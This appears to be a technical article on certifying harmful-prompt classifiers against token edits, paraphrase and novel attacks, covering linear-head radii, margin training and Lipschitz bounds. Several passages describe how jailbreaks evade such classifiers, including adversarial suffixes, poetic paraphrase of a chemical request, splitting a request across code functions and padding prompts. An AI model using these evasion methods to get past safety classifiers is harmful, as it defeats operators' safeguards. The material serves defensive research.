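# Certified robustness of harmful-prompt classifiers against token edits, paraphrase and unfamiliar attacks

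## What a robustness certificate says about a harmful-prompt classifier

A harmful-prompt classifier is a model that labels a prompt harmful or benign before a language model answers it. Companies that offer language models use these classifiers to block requests such as those for help with a chemical weapon. People try to get such requests through by rewording them or adding text, and a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning concerned with proving, before any attack happens, which changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's decision. The field developed mostly around images, where a small change is a slight shift in the brightness of some pixels. Much of the difficulty in certifying a harmful-prompt classifier arises because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts in the same way.

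### Encoder, linear head and where they sit

Many of these classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a linear head. The encoder, usually a Transformer (the network design behind current language models), turns the text into a vector h, the representation, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The linear head multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and compares the sum w·h + b with a threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models of this form that also apply a sigmoid function, which maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and label a prompt harmful if the result exceeds a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, this is equivalent to comparing the sum with ln(τ/(1−τ)). The decision is therefore still linear in h, though it is far from linear in the words because the encoder that turns them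 into h is nonlinear.

A head trained on top of a frozen model is called a linear probe. Probes are now a standard tool for studying the internals of language models (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, 2026). They add very little computation when the frozen model is the one being guarded, since that model computes its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's jailbreak defences, reports that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token. A pass through the much smaller Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion per token.

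Anthropic's defences also show where a classifier can be placed. An input classifier scores only the prompt, an output classifier scores only the answer, and an exchange classifier scores the answer together with its prompt. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. A weighted sum of the two scores then determines whether the system refuses. A certificate for the probe alone would guarantee only that an exchange reaches the second stage, not that the system refuses it.

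Guarantees based on the geometry of a classifier's linear head do not apply to classifiers without one. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built such a classifier by asking the language model Llama 2 whether a prompt was harmful and searching its reply for phrases such as "Not harmful".

### Three places to measure a change

In the question "How do I kill this process?", replacing "process" with "program" keeps the question about computers, but replacing it with "neighbour" makes it about murder. If each word is one token (the unit of text that a language model reads), both edits are the same size because each substitutes one token.

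The next place to measure is the table of token embeddings, which holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The size of the edit is now the distance between two rows of the table, which depends on how the model was trained. An attacker can only move from one row to another, so they can't take half the step from "process" to "neighbour". The last place to measure is the representation h. By then the encoder's layers have mixed the new word with all the others, and every coordinate may have changed. Ideally, training makes the harmless swap a short move and the harmful one a long move, but nothing in the architecture guarantees this. A distance of 3 in this space also has no meaning by itself, because multiplying every coordinate of h by ten and dividing every weight applied to h by ten makes all the distances ten times larger without changing the label of any text.

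Kezins and colleagues also object that the ball of radius ε, the usual neighbourhood in work on images, has no meaning for text. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes another problem, the embedding gap. Even if a classifier is proved to give every vector in a region the same label, the region can contain vectors of sentences that deserve the opposite label. It is hard to find out which sentences the region contains because the encoder can't be inverted.

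An edit that is small in characters can be large in tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a single extra space can make a tokenizer split the text quite differently, so one changed character may become several changed tokens. In their experiments, their attack's success rate fell from 88.0% to 9.3% when the tokens it had optimised did not match the tokens the model later received.

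### Perturbation sets and certificates

A guarantee must therefore state which changes it covers. The perturbation set S(x) contains every version of an input x that the guarantee covers, such as every vector within distance 0.5 of x, or every text that differs from x in at most two tokens. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same decision for every member of S(x), whatever method an attacker uses to find one. The certified radius is the largest size of change for which the proof holds at that input. The radius varies between inputs to the same classifier and can be zero for some.

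*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes a classifier that is robust on S(x), meaning its label is the same throughout, from one that is robustly correct, meaning that label is also the true one. Certified accuracy combines the two properties. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate holds at a stated radius, so it falls as the radius grows. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reached 49% on the ImageNet collection of photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best setting for each radius. An average radius hides how robustness varies between inputs. If half the prompts have a radius of four substitutions and the other half have a radius of zero, the average is two, but an attacker will target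 the half with a radius of zero.

Certificates also differ in how certain their guarantees are. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, calls a verification method deterministic if it never certifies an input whose classification some change in the set could flip, and probabilistic if it avoids that error with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Methods that estimate a vote from random samples are probabilistic.

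### Bounds from above and from below

For a harmful prompt that the classifier flags, let r* be the smallest number of token substitutions that makes it answer "benign" instead. Computing r* is rarely feasible for a large network, but attacks and certificates can bound it. If an attack succeeds with seven substitutions, r* is at most seven. If a certificate has radius two, r* is at least three. Better attacks can lower the upper bound, and better proofs can raise the lower bound. Similarly, for a whole test set, the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound.

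An upper bound can be far above the true value. One of the defences that Chen and colleagues tested was a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that a language model rates as improbable text. They first optimised attack suffixes against an undefended Llama-3-8B, then tried them on the model with the filter in place, and it refused all 50 harmful prompts. When they used the same attack to optimise suffixes against the model with the same filter in place, refusals fell to 0%. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which is crude but can't explain a drop from 100% to 0%.

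Randomness in a defence makes test attacks look even weaker. Under the same strong attack, refusal rates across three models were 80% to 88% with two defences that randomly mask or replace tokens, and 62% to 68% with one that randomly changes characters. Chen and colleagues give a good reason for not believing that these figures reflect real robustness. The attack could append 20 tokens, which is enough to turn a harmful request into a different one. They argue that the noise makes successful attacks harder to find but does not remove them.

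The lower bound can understate a classifier's robustness. When a verification method fails to certify a prompt, either some change in the set flips the decision or the method is too loose to rule that out. Li and colleagues call a method "complete" only if a failure always means a real counterexample exists. Complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, and in practice it does not scale to networks of ordinary size. Incomplete methods work on larger networks but give smaller radii. *CNN-Cert* (2018) includes this gap in its notation, where the certified bound always lies below the smallest distortion that flips the decision.

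A linear classifier avoids this dilemma. Its certified radius is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and, as Cohen and colleagues observe, some change just beyond that distance always flips the label, so the lower and upper bounds meet. In a harmful-prompt classifier, however, the linear part takes h as input, so the certificate covers changes to h rather than changes to the text the attacker types.

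### A one-sided task with a price

Most research on certificates treats all classes alike, but here the attacker wants only one kind of error, a harmful prompt that passes as benign. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this situation, using spam and malware filters as examples. It calls one class sensitive and seeks certificates only for inputs in that class. Kumar and colleagues do the same for prompts. Their Llama 2 version provably detects 92% of a set of harmful prompts despite adversarial suffixes of up to 20 tokens. For safe prompts they report a measured accuracy of 97% but no proof, on the ground that nobody tries to get an innocent question refused. That is reasonable for a chat window, but less so where a stranger can plant text in a document that someone else will submit, and where a refusal would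 serve the stranger's purpose.

False alarms are still a problem for the defender, who can increase certified robustness by accepting more of them. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the threshold is shifted so far that the classifier puts every input in the sensitive class. Its certified radius is then infinite, but it misclassifies every input from the other class. A certified radius therefore means little without the operating threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and the share of benign prompts that score above it. Operators have little room to accept more false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their test classifiers so that 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, would trigger a refusal, and their production system flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

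Chen and colleagues report a certificate that depends almost entirely on the threshold. They used randomized smoothing (a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt) to certify a GPT-4o detector, and obtained an average certified radius of 2.02 token substitutions at a threshold of 0.000046 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 in six representative configurations, the mean certified radius dropped to zero. They had chosen the low threshold by calibrating on a set of benign test questions, and they state that this does not provide an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

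In image research, a small radius covers the attacks that matter because an altered photograph has to fool a classifier without looking odd to a person. This reasoning does not carry over to harmful prompts because, as Kumar and colleagues note, a jailbreak prompt can look odd. An attacker can add a string of gibberish after the request, as long as it works.

### Kinds of change, in order of difficulty

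A small continuous shift of the representation is the easiest change to certify, and the linear guarantee covers it exactly. The guarantee applies to an attacker who can change the model's activations directly, which people who type prompts cannot do.

Word substitution swaps some tokens without changing the length of the text. The perturbation set is finite but grows fast. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants with one substitution and about 480 billion with two. The linear guarantee covers these variants only if someone can show that none of them moves h further than h's distance from the boundary. A larger radius is also not always better, because a harmful request may depend on two words, an action and a target, and stop being harmful once both are replaced. Chen and colleagues annotated their 50 prompts by hand and estimated that the harmful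 meaning survives 2.12 arbitrary substitutions on average. A classifier with a much larger radius would flag texts that are no longer harmful.

Inserting or deleting a token changes the prompt's length and shifts every later token. If "please" is added to the front of a prompt, a position-by-position comparison finds differences nearly everywhere after that single edit. Certificates for this case therefore use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The linear guarantee has the same gap as before, and the encoder now also receives a text of a different length.

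The best-known automated attacks on language models add text to the request. Kumar and colleagues cite suffixes of only 20 tokens that succeeded up to 84% of the time on models such as GPT-3.5, and the added text can be longer than the request itself. The linear guarantee doesn't help here because nothing limits how far so much new text can move h. However, the ranking by difficulty slightly overstates the difficulty of this case, because the harmful request remains intact somewhere inside the longer text, where a defender can look for it.

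A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a request but may change every token. One attack in *Constitutional Classifiers++* asks for hydrochloric acid by calling it "winter's breath", born of "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". Counting edits cannot separate such rewordings from unrelated sentences, and deciding whether a text belongs to the perturbation set requires a judgement about meaning. Distance in the encoder's representation h could replace that judgement only if the encoder placed all paraphrases of a request close together, which a proof about the classifier head cannot establish.

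Attacks of a kind absent from the training data are the hardest case. Red-teamers, who are paid to break the system, got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by splitting a harmful request across several functions in a codebase and asking the model to reassemble it. With such an attack, there may be no flagged original prompt from which to measure a change. If the encoder places the new prompt on the benign side of the boundary, the linear guarantee still holds around that point but certifies the wrong label.

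## Compute the guarantee of a linear classifier

The linear head of a harmful-prompt classifier takes a representation vector x and computes the score w·x + b. Subtracting the operating threshold from b puts the decision boundary at a score of zero, so a positive score means "harmful".

### From a score to a radius

When an attacker adds a change δ to x, the score changes by w·δ, whatever x was. The certificate therefore needs only a limit on w·δ for changes of a given size. The p-norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures that size. For p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length, for p = ∞ (the maximum norm) it is the largest change to any single coordinate, and for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes. Hölder's inequality supplies the limit:

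|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the maximum norm and the 1-norm are duals of each other. The sign of the score cannot change as long as ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ is smaller than |w·x + b|, which gives the certified radius

rₚ(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

For every w, some δ turns the inequality into an equality, so an attacker who can choose δ freely can reach the boundary at exactly this distance. The formula is old. *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm to train classifiers. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proved a lower bound for all classifiers with continuous derivatives and showed that linear classifiers attain it.

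Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (4, 2). The score is 12 + 8 − 5 = 15, and the radius depends on the norm:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Radius | Nearest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 3 | (2.2, −0.4) |
| Maximum | 3 + 4 = 7 | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 | (13/7, −1/7) |
| 1-norm | max(3, 4) = 4 | 3.75 | (4, −1.75) |

Under the Euclidean norm, the attacker moves at right angles to the boundary. Under the maximum norm, they move both coordinates by the full amount, and under the 1-norm, they put the whole change into the coordinate with the largest weight.

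Some classifiers compute one score for "harmful" and one for "benign" and choose the label with the larger score. For these, Hein and Andriushchenko's version of the formula uses the difference between the two scores as the numerator and the difference between the two weight vectors as w. If a classifier applies a threshold τ to a sigmoid output, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the boundary from a score of 0 to about 2.2. This shrinks the Euclidean radius in the example from 3 to 2.56 and increases the radius for benign prompts by the same amount.

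Testing with random noise is a poor substitute for this calculation, because most of a random change runs parallel to the boundary. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that a linear classifier can withstand random noise much larger than the smallest change that flips a decision, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest change that flipped a decision had an average length of 0.08, but random changes had to reach an average length of 0.97 before more than 1% of them flipped it.

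### The maximum-margin classifier

The formula applies to any linear classifier, however someone trained it. Training can also aim at large radii. Suppose that the training set is linearly separable, so that some w and b give every harmful example a positive score and every benign example a negative one. Usually infinitely many choices do so. The hard-margin support vector machine chooses the one whose smallest radius over the training points is as large as possible. With labels yᵢ = +1 for harmful and −1 for benign, it solves

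minimise ‖w‖_q subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any radius, so we can scale them until the nearest training point has a score of 1 or −1. Its radius is then 1/‖w‖_q, so the smallest weight vector gives the largest margin. On separable data, the most robust linear classifier, the maximum-margin classifier and the minimum-norm classifier are the same. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates this result from the robust optimization literature for general norms.

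They add that the training algorithm can determine which norm's margin grows. On separable data with an exponential loss, gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, converges to the one with the largest margin in the maximum norm. An ordinary probe may therefore approach a maximum-margin solution even if its training objective doesn't explicitly maximize the margin, though only in the limit of long training. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, found that gradient descent converges very slowly in a closely related problem, at a rate logarithmic in the number of steps.

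The margin describes only the training points, so the radius of a new prompt has to be computed from that prompt's own score. Suppose there are only two training points, a harmful one at (1.8, 2.4) and a benign one at (−0.6, −0.8). The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between them and has w = (3, 4) and b = −5. Both points have a Euclidean radius of 2, and no other line gives both a larger radius. A new input at (4, 2) has a radius of 3, but one at (1, 0.6) scores only 0.4 and has a radius of 0.08.

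With w = (3, 4), every input that scores at least 5 has a Euclidean radius of at least 1, including inputs nobody has seen before. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) gives a similar guarantee for a nonlinear classifier, with a lower bound on the change needed to move any confidently classified future point to the opposite class. Such a bound does not establish how many harmful prompts will score high enough for it to apply. Statistical learning theory can instead bound the average error, and *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) does this for robust linear classifiers using the dual norm. This guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the population the training data came from, so it does not cover attacks unlike that data.

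Maximising the margin also can't create distance that the representation lacks. Fawzi and colleagues show that if the two classes are equally frequent and b = 0, the average radius is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term proportional to the error rate. In their example, small images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and one class is very slightly brighter than the other. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by brightness, so a faint change to every pixel flips its decision. A probe with perfect test accuracy may likewise rely on a weak cue, in which case its radii will be small however well it is trained.

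### What a norm penalty protects against

Real training sets often contain examples that no linear classifier can separate. The regularised support vector machine then tolerates errors at a price. It charges each example the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), which is zero when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and it adds a penalty on the norm of w. Practitioners first adopted the penalty to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also has an exact meaning in terms of robustness. If the training data are not linearly separable, these two problems are equivalent:

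- choose w and b to minimise the total hinge loss after an adversary has moved the training points by δ₁, …, δₘ, with ‖δ₁‖ₚ + … + ‖δₘ‖ₚ ≤ c;
- choose w and b to minimise c‖w‖_q plus the total hinge loss on the original training points.

The proof assumes that the data are not separable, so every choice of w and b leaves at least one training point on the wrong side. That point has a positive loss, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on it raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖_q. Dividing the budget among several points cannot raise the total further, because moves of total size c lower the summed scores by at most c‖w‖_q, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the score falls. If the data are separable, every point might score far above 1. Part of the budget then causes no loss, and the penalty is only an upper bound on the increase.

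The condition matters for probes on language models. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can separate any 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels. Unless a probe's training set is much larger than that, its training data may well be separable, and the exact equivalence fails when they are.

The constant c is a budget that all the training points share, so it can't be read as a certified radius. With 10,000 training prompts and c = 2, the adversary may move one representation by 2, or all of them by 0.0002 each. Xu and colleagues chose a shared budget because giving each of m points its own budget of c would raise the penalty coefficient to as much as mc, which they consider far too conservative. The constant in most software also differs from c, because the standard formulation penalises the squared norm and reaches the same solutions at a different setting.

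The theorem also concerns the sum of training losses, so it doesn't certify any individual test input. Xu and colleagues connect it to test data by treating the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set. If the total disturbance is at most c, the penalised training loss bounds the total test loss. The classifier can still miss a harmful prompt when that total is low. The norm penalty is a reason to expect larger radii, but computing them still requires the dual-norm formula.

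### Different budgets for different training points

Salehi and Hassibi give each training point its own budget εᵢ, the largest Euclidean distance by which an adversary may have moved it. Their robust max-margin classifier has no constant b and minimises ‖w‖ subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 + εᵢ‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ shows that point i must lie at least εᵢ + 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, which is its own budget plus a distance that is the same for all points. Such a classifier can exist only if the data are separable, but separability alone does not guarantee it. It always exists if every budget is smaller than the ordinary maximum margin.

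The robust classifier's boundary can differ from the ordinary one's only if the budgets are unequal. With a margin of 2 and every budget equal to 0.5, for example, the reserve falls to 1.5 but the boundary doesn't move. In a simulation with 100 training points in 40 dimensions, where the adversary perturbed 40% of the points, the robust classifier generalised better than the ordinary one when the perturbations were large.

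A defender might give harmful examples a budget ε and benign examples none, since only the harmful ones come from an adversary. For a classifier with a constant b, this keeps the direction of w and moves the maximum-margin boundary by ε/2 towards the benign side. Lowering the operating threshold would give the same classifier, with the same increase in false alarms.

### Kernel machines need bounds

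A kernel machine replaces the dot product w·x with a weighted sum of similarities k(xᵢ, x) between the input and stored training examples. It is linear in a space of transformed features, but its boundary in the original space is curved, so the dual-norm formula doesn't give the distance to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko bound how steeply the score can change within a ball of radius R around x. Dividing the score by that bound gives a valid radius, capped at R. For the common Gaussian kernel, they bound the slope term by term and say the result is "not very tight".

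Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, instead compute a range that must contain every possible score. In their two-dimensional example with a quadratic kernel, each coordinate may move by up to 1 and the label never actually changes. Interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, puts the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which does not prove that the label is stable. The range is too wide because each coordinate appears in several terms, and interval arithmetic treats it as if it could be high in one term and low in another. Ranzato and Zanella also tried affine forms, expressions that record which coordinate each variation came from. These put the score between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the label is stable.

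A linear classifier written as w·x + b uses each coordinate once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of its scores. In the worked example, letting both coordinates vary by 2 gives scores from 1 to 29, and letting them vary by 2.2 lowers the minimum to −0.4. The minimum reaches zero at 15/7, matching the formula. The same arithmetic shows whether any given box of representations lies on one side of the boundary.

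### Units, spheres and the choice of norm

Rescaling even one coordinate of the representation changes the radius but no decision. Recording the example's first coordinate in units a tenth as large changes x to (40, 2) and w to (0.3, 4). The score is still 15, but the Euclidean radius rises from 3 to 3.74. Xu and colleagues point out that rescaling features amounts to assuming noise of a different shape, an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. When a pipeline standardises each coordinate before the linear head, the head's weights give a radius in standardised units. Getting the radius in the encoder's units requires dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation before taking the norm.

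A radius is easier to interpret next to another distance in the same space. Fawzi and colleagues found that the average change that flipped a decision was 0.08, while the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72, nine times as large.

Many pipelines scale every representation to length 1, which places them on a sphere. The linear certificate remains valid, but it also covers points off the sphere, which no text can produce. With b = 0 and a distance of 0.6 to the boundary, the nearest boundary point on the sphere is about 0.63 away. For a representation that points in the same direction as w, the two distances are 1 and 1.41. Hein and Andriushchenko tighten their bound for images in a similar way, by using the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If |b| is larger than ‖w‖₂, the boundary misses the sphere, and the classifier gives every prompt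 the same label. The radius refers to the scaled vector, so if the original vector had length 50 and b = 0, a radius of 0.6 corresponds to 30 before scaling.

The norm has to match the changes an attacker can make. Hein and Andriushchenko associate the maximum norm with small changes to all features and the 1-norm with changes to a few features, or only one in the extreme case. In high dimensions, the choice of norm can determine whether a certified radius looks large. If a head has 4,096 weights of equal size, its 1-norm is 64 times its Euclidean norm, so a Euclidean radius of 3 corresponds to a maximum-norm radius of less than 0.05.

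Editing text is closer to changing a limited number of features by any amount. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (Ginodi, 2010) describes an adversary from earlier work who deletes up to a fixed number of features, choosing those that contribute most to the score. In the worked example, the contributions are 12 and 8. Deleting the first leaves a score of 3, so the decision does not change under any single deletion, but deleting both leaves −5 and reverses it. For a spam filter whose features record which words occur, this is an exact certificate against removing words. It does not carry over to a head on an encoder, because the encoder's features do not stand for single words.

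## Check whether token edits stay inside the margin

The linear head from the worked example, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, gives the representation (4, 2) a score of 15 and a Euclidean radius of 3. If replacing one word in the prompt moves the representation to (−4, 8), a distance of 10, the score stays at 15 because the move is parallel to the boundary, even though it is more than three times the radius. If a different replacement moves the representation by only 3, to (2.2, −0.4), the score falls to zero.

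Whether the linear guarantee transfers to text therefore depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length. Let x be a prompt that the classifier flags, h(x) its representation, s(x) its score and S(x) the perturbation set. The classifier flags every text in S(x) exactly when

w·(h(x) − h(x′)) < s(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The left-hand side is the drop in score that an edit causes. A simpler test uses only distance and requires ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ to stay below s(x)/‖w‖₂ for every edit. Passing that test is enough for a certificate, but a prompt can fail it and still keep its label, as the move to (−4, 8) shows. Both conditions must hold for every allowed edit, so measuring how far a few hundred edits move h can't establish either. Proving either one requires deriving a bound from the encoder or checking every allowed edit.

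### Word counts give an exact certificate

The limit is easy to derive when the representation is a list of token counts. The score is then b plus the sum of the weights of all the tokens in the prompt. Replacing token t with token v lowers the score by w_t − w_v, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. The largest drop at any position comes from substituting the token with the lowest weight in the vocabulary. Because the drop at one position doesn't depend on substitutions at others, the worst k substitutions are those with the k largest drops.

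A five-token prompt with token weights 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and b = −0.2, has a score of 2.4. If the lowest weight in the vocabulary is −0.1, the largest drops at the five positions are 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Two substitutions can lower the score no further than 0.4, but three can lower it to −0.2, so the certified radius is 2. Someone could type the text that results from those three substitutions, so the certificate is exact. Computing the radius takes one pass through the prompt and a sort.

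The same check works for insertions and deletions. An inserted token lowers the score by at most 0.1, so the label stays the same through 23 insertions, and the 24th can bring the score to zero. A deletion removes the token's weight from the score. Three deletions leave 0.1 and a fourth gives −0.1, so the radius for deletions is 3. If the attacker can mix all three kinds of edit, substitution is the most damaging here because it removes a harmful word and adds a benign one at once, so the radius in edit distance is also 2.

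Some classifiers divide the counts by the length of the text, so the score is the average token weight plus b. That score is positive exactly when the sum of w_t + b over all tokens is positive, so the same method works after adding b to every weight. If b is negative, each neutral word lowers the sum, which makes padding the prompt an easy attack. Classifiers that record only whether a word occurs need more care, because removing a repeated word takes several edits.

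A word-count classifier can have an exact certificate and still classify prompts poorly. It gives the same score to two prompts with the same words in a different order, and it can tell whether "kill" refers to a process or a person only by adding up the weights of the surrounding words.

### Why the widest Euclidean margin is the wrong target

Suppose a harmful training prompt contains one suspicious word three times and three other suspicious words once each, while a benign prompt contains none of them. The count vectors are (3, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The classifier with the widest Euclidean margin has w = (3, 1, 1, 1) and b = −6. An alternative with equal weights has w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = −3.

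| Weights | Score of the harmful prompt | Euclidean radius | Deletions it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 1.73 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

The first classifier has the larger Euclidean radius, but deleting the repeated word twice reduces its score to zero. Each deletion or insertion changes the count vector by exactly 1 in the 1-norm, so the dual-norm formula divides the score by the largest weight. A few large weights therefore determine how many edits an attacker needs. The formula gives 2 for the first classifier and 3 for the second, and the classification is guaranteed not to change if the number of edits stays below that value.

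Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a support vector machine against this kind of attacker. The training loss for each example is the hinge loss after an adversary deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct decision. Training therefore minimises a loss that contains a maximisation over deletions. Globerson and Roweis replaced this inner maximisation with its linear-programming dual, which turns the whole task into one quadratic program. The program has on the order of n·d variables for n examples and d features, compared with n + d for an ordinary support vector machine. They considered it practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

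They trained on only 50 emails at a time and compared the two methods as they deleted more words from the test emails. On a public collection with 57 word features, the robust classifier made fewer errors even with no words deleted. On one author's mail, with 185 features, it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both classifiers were no better than always guessing the more common class. These measured error rates show that the training method helps, but they don't certify the classification of any individual email.

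Spreading the weights evenly is a less demanding way to achieve something similar. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) builds on the equivalence Xu and colleagues proved between norm penalties and shared attack budgets. When an attacker wants to change few words, the 1-norm measures the size of the attack, and the matching penalty is on the largest weight, which tends to produce many weights of equal size. In tests on spam and malicious PDF files, the support vector machine with this penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

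*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) studies Android malware detection and proves that, when features lie between 0 and 1, changing K features lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. Its secure classifier caps every weight during training. In tests where the attacker knew the weights and the thresholds allowed 1% false positives, an ordinary support vector machine fell to 60% detection after two changed features, and the capped version did so after fifteen. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary classifier and 0.5 in the capped one. The cap slightly reduced detection when nobody was attacking.

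The evenness of a classifier's weights has to be judged over the changes an attacker can make. In the PDF experiment, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them without breaking the file. Demontis and colleagues found that their general measure of evenness ranked one classifier below the ordinary support vector machine, even though that classifier withstood the attack better. Similarly, an attacker who must keep a harmful request intelligible can easily add harmless words, but removing the words that name the target may defeat the purpose. For such an attacker, the most negative weights matter most, and a certificate can use separate lists of score drops for additions and removals.

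### Bounds through a transformer

A transformer has no fixed table of weights that shows how much each edit lowers the score, so the usual substitute is a Lipschitz bound, a number K such that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input. If an edit moves the token embeddings by at most e, then h moves by at most K·e, and the edit cannot change the label when K·e is below the radius of the linear head.

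The first step of this calculation is sound. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) represents each position as a vector with a 1 at the entry for its token and 0s elsewhere. Changing a token moves the 1 to another entry, so changing k tokens moves the input by at most √(2k). The embedding table W stretches this distance by at most a factor of ‖W‖, so the embeddings move by at most √2·‖W‖·√k. The limit for four substitutions is therefore twice the limit for one.

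In the next layers, the same paper's bound multiplies the embedding movement by one factor for attention, which mixes information between tokens, and another for the feed-forward part. The attention factor grows with the number of tokens. For a 20-token prompt and a block with 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, with every weight matrix scaled to norm 1, the combined factor is about 78. If the same factor applied to each of twelve blocks, the bound for the whole encoder would be about 5 × 10²². A head radius of 3 would then certify an embedding movement of less than 10⁻²², far too small to cover replacing one token with another.

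Multiplying the factors gives a valid but loose upper bound, because successive layers need not stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The overestimate compounds with depth. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe a 110-layer linear network whose true constant is about 235, while the product of its layer bounds is about 10¹⁰. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so tighter methods still give only an upper bound.

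Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant that holds for all possible inputs, because its weights depend on products of pairs of token vectors, which grow with the square of the vectors' size. Real embeddings come from a finite table, so their size is limited and a bound exists. Delattre and Cao also discuss redesigned attention that has a finite constant without this limit, but the known bounds still grow with sequence length and are useless for prompts of thousands of tokens.

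Training can keep the bound small, but this lowers accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the weight norms of language models throughout training, modified the attention and removed the normalisation layers. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an unconstrained model. When they relaxed the limits enough to match the unconstrained model, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. They suspect that this figure is far above the true sensitivity, because the largest activation they saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. But activations measured on ordinary text can't replace a bound in a proof about adversarial text. They tested only next-token prediction, and a harmful-prompt classifier might tolerate a tighter constraint because it has only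 two labels to separate.

Starting the calculation closer to the head leaves out some layers, which makes the certified radius larger. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing errors in language classifiers, divides the margin by the Lipschitz bound of the last part of the network to get a certified radius around an inner representation. This certificate covers changes to the representation, so applying it to text also requires a limit on how far a token edit can move that representation through the earlier layers.

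A good classifier must let a single word change, such as replacing "process" with "neighbour", move h across the boundary. Even an exact Lipschitz constant has to allow for this large movement because it holds for every prompt, so it gives a loose limit for substitutions that hardly matter. Interval bounds can be tighter because they are computed separately for each prompt.

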